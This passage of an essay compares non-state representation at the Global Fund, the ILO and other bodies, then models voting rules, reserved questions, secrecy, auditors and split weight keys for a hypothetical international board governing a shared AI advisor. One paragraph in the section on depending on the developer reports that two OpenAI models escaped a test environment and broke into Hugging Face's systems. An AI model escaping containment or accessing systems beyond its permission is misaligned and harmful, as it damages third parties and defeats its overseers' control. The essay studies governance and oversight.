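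In April 2024 the Global Fund's board discussed a proposal to put each country's health work under one plan, one budget and one report. According to the Developing Country NGO Delegation's *Key Outcomes from the 51st Global Fund Board Meeting* (2024), the delegation warned that health ministries could then cut work on human rights and gender equality, and asked whether communities would keep their place in decisions. The Fund's staff said this would not happen and added a fourth element, "one assurance", but the delegation remained cautious. It had also asked the board to lead a response to punitive laws and to more fully include transgender people, people who use drugs and prisoners, whom many governments would prefer not to discuss.

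NGOs can apply to the Fund without the national committee if their country has no legitimate government, is in conflict, or suppresses or refuses to work with civil society. A network of drug users in Thailand won a grant of about $1.3 million this way in 2003, the same year that more than 2,000 people were killed in an anti-drug campaign there.

### Russia without the Russian government

Russian NGOs have used Global Fund money for HIV work that their government opposed. The Eurasian Harm Reduction Association's *Joint Civil Society Statement on Russia Global Fund* (2019) accuses the government of replacing public health with repression and criminalisation. It reports that more than 1.3 million HIV cases had been registered by the end of 2018, about 70% of them linked to injecting drugs, and that about 35% of people living with HIV were receiving treatment.

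In 2004 the Global Fund awarded $88.74 million to the Open Health Institute, a Russian NGO, which worked with other groups in 10 of the country's 83 regions. When the grant expired in 2009, the board added $24 million and two more years, even though it acknowledged that Russia was by then too rich to qualify (Global Fund, *Round 3 HIV Grant in Russian Federation*, 2009). The board could therefore set aside the income limit when it chose to.

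Aidspan's *Russia in transition from recipient to donor of Global Fund grants* reports that Russia abolished its national committee in 2013, leaving NGOs in charge of two remaining grants. The NGOs then won another grant of about $12 million for 2015–2017 under what people in the field call the NGO rule, and none of the money went to the government. They set up their own coordinating committee, with no government officials on it.

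Varentsov's *Russia may struggle to sustain results achieved in its last Global Fund HIV grant* (2022) reports that the grant paid for 17 programmes for people who inject drugs, five for men who have sex with men and five for sex workers. Smaller grants helped groups challenge legal barriers and defend people's rights. The programme met 102% of its targets on average. Varentsov sat on the coordinating committee and had reason to praise the work, but that figure comes from the Fund's own assessment. When the grant ended, the government was unwilling to keep the services going.

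The current rule is in paragraph 9b of the eligibility policy that the Global Fund (2024) adopted in November 2024. It applies only to HIV, and a country must meet four conditions:

1. It has an upper-middle income.
2. At least 1% of its population has HIV, or at least 5% of a key population.
3. It is not on the OECD's list of countries that may receive official aid. The list leaves out members of the G8, which Russia belonged to until 2014.
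4. There are demonstrated barriers to funding services for key populations. The Fund's staff look at the country's human rights record and at laws or policies that seriously restrict those services.

NGOs or a mixed committee must submit the request, and the government may not receive the money directly. Russia easily met the second condition because between 48% and 75% of people who injected drugs in seven cities had HIV. The country qualified again for 2020–2022. A Global Fund paper lists a $2.8 million award for Russia's COVID-19 response as 28.1% of the country's allocation, which implies an allocation of about $10 million.

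Russia no longer meets the first condition. The Global Fund's *Eligibility List 2026* (2026) classes it as a high-income country, so its NGOs cannot apply under the rule for 2026–2028. They also cannot get the transition money that the Fund gives to many countries losing eligibility, because its policy excludes countries that have become high-income. In August 2025, The Moscow Times' *Russian HIV Nonprofit Loses All State Funding, Putting Services at Risk* (2025) reported that AIDS.Center, a leading support group, had already failed twice that year to get state grants for services including testing and emergency drugs.

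The rule was meant for people whose government would not pay for their care, but they lost its protection when the average Russian income rose. A rich state can refuse to fund clean needles as easily as a poor one. One possible way around the limit is a regional application, which can include an ineligible country if at least 51% of the countries in it qualify. The Fund has financed a regional programme that covered both Russia and Ukraine during the war. Aidspan's *A Global Fund regional program amid the war in Eastern Europe* questions whether the Fund's staff were ignoring the NGO rule in that programme.

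It is hard to say how much the non-state seats on the board contributed. The board kept the NGO rule in May 2018 and again in 2024, but there is no record of who argued for it or whether it was ever in danger. In September 2018 the Russian committee appealed to the board's delegation of NGOs from developed countries for continued funding. That delegation could raise the matter without Moscow's permission, though no board member had to answer to the Russians. In November 2024 the Developing Country NGO Delegation defended funding for civil society in upper-middle-income countries because it could "reach people who no one else can reach".

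### Countries outside the membership

Only member states send delegates to the ILO, so nobody there can represent North Korea, Bhutan or Taiwan. Workers in those places may get some help from unions elsewhere. For instance, a Taiwanese union federation belongs to the International Trade Union Confederation, which settles the names of the Governing Body's worker members before the election. The Taiwanese federation therefore has a small part in choosing voting members of the Governing Body, but it is one of more than 300 affiliates and cannot nominate a candidate of its own.

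The kind of complaint that helped Solidarity could not help these workers. Blondel and Buch could file a complaint against Poland because it had ratified the two conventions. A state that has never joined the ILO has ratified none, so a French delegate could describe conditions in a North Korean labour camp to the Conference but could not start the same kind of inquiry.

The Global Fund's NGO seats depend less on what states do. Their holders represent NGOs from broad groups of countries, so someone can speak about a country's people even if the country has not joined anything. In April 2024 the Developing Country NGO Delegation told the board that it lacked good evidence on how countries had fared after they stopped receiving the Fund's support, and that it could not plan properly without knowing what had to change for them. Those countries no longer had grants to defend, but the delegation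 had a reason to ask about them because its members could expect more countries to lose support.

Colonies were once the largest group outside the ILO's membership. Article 3 of the ILO Constitution still lets a state responsible for a dependent territory bring extra advisers to the ILO's Conference, including people the state nominates as the territory's representatives. Britain, which still governs Bermuda's foreign affairs, could, for example, bring a Bermudian union leader. Like any other adviser, she could vote only as a stand-in for the delegate she accompanied, and she could speak only if that delegate asked and the Conference's president gave special permission.

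Her position would depend largely on which delegate she accompanied. A British workers' delegate might let her criticise the British government, but a government delegate almost certainly would not. Either way, Britain would have nominated her, and the Constitution does not oblige it to bring anyone. People with a serious grievance against the ruling state are therefore the least likely to benefit.

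The ILO treated Namibia more generously, admitting it as a member in 1978, twelve years before independence, while South Africa was illegally occupying the territory. The UN Council for Namibia, a body of other UN members, acted as its government. South Africa could not control the seat, but it went to foreign diplomats rather than to people Namibians had elected. The arrangement also needed broad agreement among states that South Africa had no right to rule Namibia, and no such agreement exists about Taiwan.

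### Peoples without a state

Indigenous peoples have come closest to equal numbers with governments in the UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues, created in 2000. The UN's Economic and Social Council elects eight of the forum's sixteen members from government nominees. The council's president appoints the other eight after consulting Indigenous organisations, which put forward candidates from seven regions. All sixteen serve as independent experts, so neither governments nor Indigenous organisations can give them orders.

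A Sámi candidate from northern Europe, unlike a workers' delegate at the ILO, does not need approval from a government she may want to criticise. But the Forum only advises the council, and governments can ignore its recommendations.

A people must also count as Indigenous to use the Forum, and some governments, including China's, deny that their countries have any Indigenous peoples. Dolkun Isa, an exiled Uyghur leader, attended the Forum in 2017 as an accredited NGO participant, but UN security guards removed him from the building. He was admitted the following year after American and German diplomats intervened. Although governments nominated only half of the Forum's members, Isa still needed help from friendly governments to attend.

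Six Indigenous organisations sit on the Arctic Council alongside the eight Arctic states. Its 1996 founding declaration calls them permanent participants and requires the states to consult them fully. They can speak on any subject and propose projects, but only the states make decisions, by consensus. Some represent a people whose land is divided among several states. The Inuit Circumpolar Council, for example, speaks for Inuit in Alaska, Canada, Greenland and Russia, so no single government can claim to speak for all the people it represents.

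RAIPON, which represents Indigenous peoples of Russia's north on the Arctic Council, shows how little protection a permanent seat gives. In November 2012 Russia's justice ministry ordered it to suspend its work. The other members of the Arctic Council, including the states, asked for its return. RAIPON resumed work in 2013 and then elected as its president Grigory Ledkov, a member of parliament for the ruling party. In March 2022 he publicly supported the invasion of Ukraine. The Arctic Council had saved the seat but could not control who filled it, and the new leadership was much closer to the government that had tried to close the organisation.

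Refugees have had even less representation. The UN refugee agency answers to an Executive Committee of governments, which approves its budget and adopts conclusions on how states should protect refugees. Bangladesh is a member, but the Rohingya in its camps have no representative of their own there, and Bangladesh may want them to return to Myanmar before they think it is safe.

Refugee-led groups have asked for a regular place in these meetings. So far they have mostly attended as advisers to friendly governments. In 2019, Canada included a refugee in its delegation to the first Global Refugee Forum, a large conference on aid and resettlement, and campaigners have since persuaded other countries to do the same. At the second forum, in 2023, more than 300 of the about 4,200 participants were refugees.

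An adviser in Canada's delegation can correct officials who have never lived in a refugee camp, and may change what Canada says. But Canada chooses the adviser and decides whether to accept the advice. The adviser from Bermuda would be in much the same position, except that a refugee can look for a more sympathetic country to attend with. Bangladesh would be unlikely to make a Rohingya leader the same offer, even though its government's decisions affect her most.

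### Workers with nobody to send

People can go unheard because they are not organised, even when their government is neither hostile nor absent. The ILO estimates that more than two billion people, well over half of all workers, have informal jobs with little or no legal protection. They include street traders, waste pickers and most farm labourers in poor countries. Their country's workers' delegate to the ILO nominally represents them, but usually comes from a union whose members have contracts.

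Employers and unions oppose seats for NGOs in general. Louis also found that unions feared bringing NGOs into the ILO could make it accept kinds of work that are bad for workers, an objection that applies to informal workers' associations. A street traders' association might want permits and a safe place to sell, while a union official might want the traders to have proper jobs. The union official would have a vote and the association would not, though both could be sincere.

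In 2015 the International Labour Organization adopted a compromise, the non-binding Recommendation No. 204. It says that when governments consult unions and employers' organisations about informal work, those organisations should include representatives of informal workers' own membership groups. This would give informal workers' groups influence inside the existing organisations, but only as much as the unions allowed.

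Domestic workers used this arrangement successfully before the ILO wrote it down. There are about 76 million of them, and about three-quarters are women. Most work alone in private houses, where it is hard for a union to hold meetings. From 2009, an international network of domestic workers' organisations, hosted by an established union federation, prepared for the ILO's talks on a new convention. Myrtle Witbooi, a South African former domestic worker, led the network.

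The talks took place at the Conferences of 2010 and 2011. The network had no votes, so it worked through the people who did. Halimah Yacob, a Singaporean trade unionist, spoke for the workers' group in the committee that drafted the text. According to Louis, about a dozen national delegations in 2011, including those of Belgium, Brazil and the United Kingdom, brought people from associations or unions that specialised in domestic work. They could brief delegates during the negotiations instead of having to approach them outside the room.

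The Conference adopted the convention in June 2011 by 396 votes to 16, with 63 abstentions. Louis concludes that NGOs did not radically change the balance of power in the talks, since governments, employers and unions still made the decisions. Louis is right about who voted but may undervalue what the visitors knew, since few delegates had slept in an employer's kitchen or had an employer keep their passport. The opposition may also have been weaker than usual, because households employ most domestic workers and the employers' delegates mainly represented companies.

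Platform workers faced organised companies when the ILO negotiated its 2026 convention on their work. Many drivers and couriers belong to no union, so most had no part in choosing the people who reached the agreement with employers, but the convention still covers them. Cooperatives, which also have no vote, welcomed it. The International Cooperative Alliance's *ILC adopts first Treaty on Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2026) says the convention extends protection to hundreds of millions of workers, including those in cooperatives.

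The convention also reaffirms platform workers' right to organise and to collective representation. If governments enforce this, drivers may be able to choose their own delegates to the next negotiation. Until then, their interests are best protected where they match those of existing unions. For example, a union delegate may argue against self-employed status when a driver wants to keep it.

### What made the successes possible

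Each group that got a result had an ally whose rights the opposing government could not take away. Poland could silence Wałęsa but not a French workers' delegate. Even if Russia abolished its national committee, the Global Fund could still pay an NGO directly. Refugee advisers and advisers from dependent territories lack this protection because a state decides whether they attend.

The allies also had reasons of their own to help. French and Norwegian unionists saw an attack on Solidarity as an attack on unions, and supporting it required little sacrifice from their members. Unions that helped domestic workers could hope to recruit them. Help is less certain when the excluded group wants something the seat-holder's members would have to give up, as informal workers sometimes do. The Rohingya have a harder problem, since no group with votes at the refugee agency shares their position.

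Votes were less useful than the rights to file a complaint, invite a speaker, bring an adviser and receive money without a ministry's signature. Government votes alone would have been enough to approve the Polish inquiry, and domestic workers' organisations influenced their convention without casting a vote. Votes probably helped groups gain those other rights, since an organisation has more reason to grant them to people who can block its decisions. But UN bodies have granted some of them, such as the right to invite a speaker, to groups without votes.

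Almost all the people who succeeded had organised before they needed help. Solidarity was legal for sixteen months, during which it recruited millions of members and met foreign unionists. The Open Health Institute had run a large grant for years before Russia abolished its national committee. A people whose government has never let it form an association would have no leader like Wałęsa to sign a mandate, and an ally abroad could not easily tell whom to believe.

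These cases are also a biased sample. Newsletters, witnesses and a historian documented Solidarity's case, but a banned union that found no ally like Blondel may have left no record. We can therefore learn how some people got through, but not how many tried.

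## What would such seats do on the board of a shared AI advisor?

No shared AI advisor exists, so the boards described here are hypothetical. They suggest that non-state groups could block changes if they had enough votes and voted together. Votes alone would not let these groups ask the advisor questions or read its answers. For people no government represents, the rights to ask and to read may matter more than votes.

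### Twenty-four seats

Suppose a board has 24 members with one vote each, and a motion needs two-thirds of all 24, or 16 votes. Any nine members can then block it. The table compares two ways of dividing the seats.

| How the non-state members vote | Governments needed, with 16 government and 8 non-state seats | Governments needed, with 15 government and 9 non-state seats |
|---|---|---|
| All in favour | 8 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
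| Four in favour, the rest against | 12 of 16 | 12 of 15 |
| All against | 16 of 16 | Motion fails |

Sixteen governments voting together can pass any motion, but fifteen need one more vote from a non-state member. The extra non-state seat makes this difference only when the governments are unanimous. If one of the sixteen dissents, eight non-state members can already block the motion if none of them supports it.

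Nine non-state seats also protect less than they seem to, because the fifteen governments need to win over only one of the nine to end the veto. They would look for the member easiest to win over, perhaps a company hoping for a contract or an NGO that one of the governments controls.

Separate majorities would make the non-state members' veto harder to remove by capturing seats. If a motion needed two-thirds of the governments and two-thirds of the nine non-state members, much as the Global Fund requires of its two groups, any four non-state members could block it, even if the other five had been captured. But four organisations could also block something that every government and the other five organisations wanted, which would be hard to defend if the four were AI companies.

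The board would also have to decide how to count abstentions. If the two-thirds rule applied only to votes cast, two abstentions among the nine would leave 22 votes and lower the threshold to 15, so the governments could pass the motion alone.

### One percentage point

Under the weighted voting in MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI, the nine founders hold 67% of the votes, just over the two-thirds needed for major decisions. If every share carried a vote and one percentage point moved from the founders to non-state seats, the founders would have 66% and could no longer pass a major decision alone.

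This doesn't give the non-state seats a veto. The founders are two-thirds of a point short, and any other government with that many votes can make up the difference, including a country with just over 1% of the investment, which is enough for a place on the board of governors. The non-state point decides the result only when all other votes in favour total at least 65⅔% but less than 66⅔%. To block a motion alone, the non-state seats would need more than a third of all votes, which is more than the plan leaves for everyone outside the founding group.

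The United States could give up the point and lose little voting power. With 51% instead of 52%, it would still win every ordinary vote alone, and on major decisions it would need 15⅔ points from other members instead of 14⅔. But non-state groups would gain little from the point unless it came with access to the meetings and the papers.

### What a blocking vote could stop

A blocking vote keeps the existing rule in force, so its value depends on who wrote the first rules. On the board with fifteen governments and nine non-state members, a blocking vote would have a different effect on each main decision.

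If the founders had opened the advisor to universities and hospitals, the nine could keep it open. But they would need seven governments to join them to open it if the founders had limited it to member governments.

If a government proposed that the advisor refuse all questions about detention camps on grounds of national security, the nine could block the change, but they could not remove such a refusal if it were already in the founding rules. They could also block a motion to keep answers secret for five years instead of one, but they could not force the release of a particular answer.

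The nine would have less leverage over retraining. They could delay a new model until outsiders had tested it, but the old model would stay in use in the meantime, with whatever faults it had. If those faults were serious, other members would know that the nine could not keep objecting for long. The nine could also reject an auditor with close ties to the developer, but they could not appoint an auditor themselves.

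Non-state representatives would have the most leverage when a state applies to join, because the applicant wants something from the board. They could refuse to admit the state until it promised to let its minorities use the advisor. Suspending a member would be much harder, since any board action takes 16 votes. Even if every non-state representative voted to suspend a government for using the advisor to hunt dissidents, seven other governments would have to vote to punish a fellow government.

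If some rules had expiry dates, members with enough votes to block a decision could also end those rules by refusing to renew them. For example, if the limit on who may ask the advisor questions lapsed every two years unless 16 members renewed it, nine members could end it by voting no. Founders might accept this for rules on access and publication, but it would be reckless to accept it for the ban on designing pathogens.

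### A share of the questions

A treaty could instead reserve part of the advisor's time for questions from non-state members, since even a strong veto would not let them ask any. If they had 5% of its time and the advisor answered 10,000 questions of similar length a year, they could ask 500, or about 55 for each of nine members. A delegate for stateless people could ask questions that the governments concerned might never ask, such as which refugee camps were likely to flood in the next monsoon, or how many people a prison system held, judging from satellite pictures and food purchases.

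Groups could use this right without a majority, so it would suit small groups without allies. The share should be measured in computing time, because staff could meet a quota of questions with hurried answers. The right would also need an appeals panel, because if the advisor's staff alone decided which questions were dangerous, they could reject those that were merely embarrassing. The ordinary refusal rules would have to apply too, or a government-organised NGO could use its 55 questions to trace exiles.

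The closest precedents are fairly weak. MacAskill's draft treaty lets countries "in good standing" buy access only to models that the project chooses to open, according to Forethought. A persecuted minority would depend on someone else buying access. A former member of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US watchdog, describes on about:intel how NGOs without access to classified information suggested questions for the board to ask intelligence agencies. The board published a memo about their suggestions after a session in December 2014. Board members could share only limited views with the NGOs, so the NGOs could influence the questions without learning whether the agencies had answered them well.

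A right to see answers would fill that gap, particularly if it included a record of what governments had asked.

| What a delegate might want | Blocking vote | Reserved questions | Right to see questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a new refusal rule | Yes, with enough votes | No | No |
| Find out how many people a prison system holds | No | Yes, if the rules allow the question | Only if somebody else asked |
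| Learn that a government asked how to find exiles | No | No | Yes |
| Notice that retraining has changed the answers on a subject | No | Yes, by asking the same question before and after | Yes, if others ask similar questions |

### Keeping secrets

Governments would worry about leaks if NGOs could see the advisor's answers. The Global Fund offers some evidence on this, because NGOs and patients' delegates see its board papers before the public does, as governments do.

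The Fund's best-known leak occurred during its 2017 search for an Executive Director. Garmaise reports in *What Went Wrong with the Selection Process for a New Executive Director?* that board members and their alternates received an extremely confidential report on three finalists on 13 February. Scores of people seem to have had copies almost at once, and The New York Times printed the names two days later. One finalist, former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark, withdrew. The board chose nobody and restarted the search. Garmaise does not identify the leaker, who could have worked for a government, a company or an NGO.

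Names leaked again in 2026, before the nominating committee had finished its work. *Despite Frictions, Global Fund Asserts Confidentiality Rules and Schedule* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that the Global Fund kept its confidentiality rules but planned to publish the finalists' names once the board had the list. That left less to leak at the stage where the 2017 search had gone wrong. The search stayed on schedule, and the Fund announced its choice on 28 October.

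If an AI advisor's board leaked a list of flaws in the software that runs power stations, it couldn't take the list back. Boards usually protect secrets of this kind by letting fewer people into the room. The Global Fund's *Attendance at Restricted Sessions of the Board* (2009) limited closed sessions to voting members and their alternates, and required the Chair to exclude non-voting members in most cases. A patients' delegate could therefore stay while a UN agency with a voice but no vote waited outside. The Global Fund's *Documents Policy* (2012) kept recordings of these sessions confidential. Under a similar rule, a vote on an AI advisor's board would be valuable even if it never changed a decision, because it would let the holder attend closed sessions.

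Governments sometimes let outsiders read secret texts without giving them votes. The advisory committees on American trade policy include unions, environmental groups and consumer groups as well as businesses, according to USTR, the US trade negotiator's office. Economic Liberties, a campaign group that wants the texts published, says advisers get security clearances and can read American proposals on a website, while members of Congress have to visit a secure room. GAO, the US government's auditor, describes a 2004 manual with rules for showing classified and trade-sensitive information to the industry committees.

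The system has not given every group equal access. Senator Warren's office complained in a letter to three members of President Biden's cabinet that corporate lobbyists held roughly 80% of the places on the industry committees. The figure leaves out the labour and environment committees, so it exaggerates business control of the whole system. But it does show that business gains most when a government picks the outsiders it trusts.

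Security clearance would be harder in a consortium of rival governments. If every member government could reject a delegate as a security risk, China could keep out any Uyghur, and governments could use vetting to control who fills the seats, as they do elsewhere by capturing nominations. A joint vetting office could apply one standard to all delegates, including those from governments, and give its reasons to an appeals panel. Governments might still refuse to give the office their intelligence on a candidate.

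The board could avoid part of the problem, because its members would not need to read most dangerous answers. They do not need to see a pathogen design to decide whether the advisor should help with one. For the worst subjects, the board could tell all delegates only the number and type of requests, and let a few technical staff examine the details. Software flaws are different, because whoever repairs them needs the details. An electricity company would have a better claim to see an answer about a flaw than an NGO or most foreign ministries would.

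Clearance would also make it harder for a delegate to serve the people she represents. She might read that a government had asked the advisor how to trace them, and then be forbidden to warn them. An exception for threats to life would help, but the governments whose questions she might reveal would probably resist it.

### When almost everyone is affected

The Global Fund can identify people living with HIV, and the ILO can usually tell employers from workers. A shared advisor's answers on medicine, trade and weapons would affect almost everyone, so "affected communities" would no longer describe a particular group. If nine seats were divided evenly among eight billion people, each would represent about 890 million.

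The board could reserve seats for people whom no member government represents, rather than for everyone it affects. One seat might go to minorities whom member governments repress, another to people in states outside the consortium, and a third to stateless people. Governments might accept such broad categories more easily, because China, for example, would not have to accept a seat named for the Uyghurs. But the delegate for repressed minorities would speak for dozens of peoples in different countries, some of whom claim the same land.

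Reserved questions would be easier to divide than a vote. A delegate has to vote yes or no for everyone in the constituency, but could give 55 questions to 55 different peoples, and one group's question would not cancel another's. Some peoples would still get no question, and the delegate could show favouritism in choosing whom to help.

### Emergencies

A board of 24 would be slow in a crisis. MacAskill gives "swifter decision-making" as one reason to let the United States settle ordinary questions alone. Bayer proposes emergency units that could meet within hours, with advice from national authorities and scientists. Bayer does not list civil society among these advisers, although it would have equal representation in the organisation as a whole.

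The Global Fund's bylaws (2022) let its Chair and Vice-Chair act together on urgent matters between meetings. They must tell the board immediately, explain why the decision could not wait, and report in full at the next meeting. The two posts alternate between the donor and implementer groups, so someone from the NGO and community side can hold one, as the present Vice-Chair does.

An advisor's board could let two officers immediately stop the advisor from answering a type of question, but not let them permit a new type. The stop would end after, say, 14 days unless the board renewed it. If renewal required a two-thirds vote, nine members could end the stop by voting no. This would let them prevent a government from using a false emergency to hide a subject for years. They could also end a stop that was still necessary, so the rule would be safer if a simple majority could renew a stop once.

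### Depending on the developer

Employers have votes in the ILO, but no employer builds the systems the ILO relies on. An advisor's developer would know far more about it than any delegate, and could change it in ways that looked too minor to report. The board's vote on retraining would mean little if it didn't know about those changes.

The developer may not know what its own models have done. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. A board that relied only on the developer's reports would have found out late. Non-state members would therefore gain more from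 the right to appoint an auditor with full access to the model than from a few extra votes.

MacAskill also proposes physical controls. Leaders of all the founding countries would have switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allows it, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders. The 24-seat board could extend this to its nine non-state members. If unlocking the weights took 16 of 24 parts, those nine could prevent a transfer to a new data centre even if the developer ignored their votes.

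That veto would be real but fragile. Small NGOs would have to protect their parts from the best state hackers. If seven governments stole all nine parts, they would have the sixteen needed to unlock the model. And if the nine lost their parts in an accident, the remaining fifteen parts could never unlock it.

### Seats for AI companies

AI companies would be the obvious counterpart to the ILO's employers, since they have the knowledge and would have to carry out many of the board's decisions. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case for bringing leading AI companies into the core group at international AI summits. It suggests observer status for them if only countries can be members. Two of its thirty co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, though the paper notes that not every author agrees with every recommendation.

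A company with a seat could have a sharper conflict of interest than employers have in the ILO. An employer who votes on a labour convention is one of millions it will cover, while a company that votes on who builds the advisor could be voting on its own contract. The Global Fund faced a milder version of this problem in 2017, when one finalist for Executive Director had recently run Cipla, a drug company that sold to the Fund. Garmaise reports that the head of the nominating committee dismissed a complaint about this on the grounds that a past role as a supplier was not a current conflict. That reasoning would not apply to a company that was still building the advisor.

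Excluding the companies from such votes is meant to protect the board from them, but it could also leave the other non-state members unable to block a motion. Suppose the nine non-state seats consist of three for companies, three for their staff and three for civil society. If the companies withdraw and the threshold becomes two-thirds of the remaining 21 members, a motion needs 14 votes, and the fifteen governments can pass it alone. Keeping the threshold at 16 would avoid this.

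Bayer would let companies help regulate access to models but not define the categories of risk by themselves. Making companies observers with a duty to answer the board's questions would limit their role further. The board would get their knowledge without giving them votes, and they would probably still have plenty of influence.

### Seats for their staff

Employees of AI companies could contradict their managers about what a model does, much as the ILO's founders hoped workers would contradict ministers about factories. They have shown that they can organise across rival companies. On 28 July 2026, employees of several leading developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to slow the automation of AI research. The statement did not ask for an immediate pause.

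*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list as it stood that day, with 1,134 signatories, and Nolan counted more than 1,200 the next day. Almost a quarter of the 1,134 were anonymous, which suggests that some people did not feel free to sign openly.

The letter is weaker evidence of a separate workers' voice than it looks from the numbers. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI also expressed support as a company, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The Decoder notes that the signatories disagree with one another. Nobody elected them, and they cannot instruct or replace a delegate. If staff delegates voted as their employers did, the companies would in effect have six of the nine seats.

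A union at Google DeepMind would be more independent. Fortune reported in May 2026 that 98% of the Communication Workers Union members who voted there had backed a bid for recognition, amid anger about military uses of Google's AI. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports that talks with the company failed, and that on 12 November two unions asked a UK government body to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. The company said it had acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides.

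Bot Mutiny gives the number of people who would be covered as about 1,000, while *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) gives it as 1,200. Some organisers want the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. Staff with that right could decline to carry out a harmful retraining, whatever the board had decided.

A staff delegate would need protection from her employer. International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) reports that DeepMind researchers have asked Google to remove contract clauses that they say could silence warnings about AI. A delegate bound by such clauses might know that a safety test had failed and be unable to tell the board. The consortium's contract could require the developer to waive them for delegates and not dismiss anyone for what they say to the board.

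Even a free and elected staff delegate would represent a small, well-paid group, many of whom may own shares in their employer. She could inform the board about the model, but she would not represent the people whose jobs it changed well. Ordinary unions could represent some of those people, though with the same gaps in membership as in the ILO.

### The case against seats

Opponents of non-state votes could first argue that they make deadlock more likely. Suppose testers find that the advisor gives subtly false answers about vaccines, and fourteen of the fifteen governments want to retrain it. If only governments had votes, ten would be enough. With nine non-state members on the board, the fourteen need two more votes, and each organisation can ask for something in return. A company may want a longer contract, and an NGO may want the release of an unrelated answer. While they bargain, people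 would still be getting false answers as they make decisions about their children's health.

The board could reduce this danger by setting different thresholds for different decisions. It could require only 13 votes to suspend answers on a subject or approve an urgent repair, so 15 governments could do either alone. Loosening safeguards or extending secrecy would still require 16. Someone would have to decide which repairs were urgent, and a government could describe censorship as a repair. An expiry date and a later audit would limit this abuse but not prevent it.

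Governments can cause deadlock too. When the Global Fund failed to choose an executive director in 2017, a consultant cited by Garmaise thought a "blocking minority" had opposed each finalist. Some commentators thought the United States, the largest donor, might find all three unacceptable. Others blamed haste, since the board had allowed 105 days for the search, and the 2012 search had taken 187. Removing the NGOs from the board would not have solved either problem.

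Shared votes also make it harder to know whom to blame. If the advisor helped someone cause a disaster, ministers could point out that patients' groups and unions had approved the rules. Voters could dismiss the ministers but not the groups. Delegates may also have conflicting duties. Under the Global Fund's bylaws, members represent their constituencies and, subject to that role, must act in the best interests of the Fund. If these duties conflicted, a delegate could always cite one as an excuse for neglecting the other.

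Publishing each member's vote and reasons would answer much of this objection. It would probably show who was to blame more clearly than a board of governments that reported only a consensus would. But publication would not work for votes that rested on sealed answers, and it could endanger a delegate with relatives in a repressive country. The objection still holds in those cases, which is a reason to give non-state members fewer votes on secret questions than on general rules.

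The hardest objection is that the founders might not join. A country that leads in AI can already control its own companies, and the US government showed in 2026 how quickly it could do so. Nolan describes how Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and how OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. A president who could do that alone would have to accept that a refugee group in Geneva might cast the deciding vote on an American model. MacAskill worries that adding countries could make the project's secrets harder to protect, and NGOs would add more people to vet. If the United States stayed out, the board would have little to govern, so the non-state groups' votes would have little effect.

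The founders would have less reason to object to rights that do not reduce their votes. They could give non-state groups 5% of the questions without reducing governments' control over the rules. They could also add one or two non-state votes on general rules, too few to block anything, and let the non-state members choose an auditor. An expiry date like the one in MacAskill's treaty would give these groups a time to ask for more. By then they could point to useful questions they had asked and secrets they had kept, though their opponents could point to any leaks.
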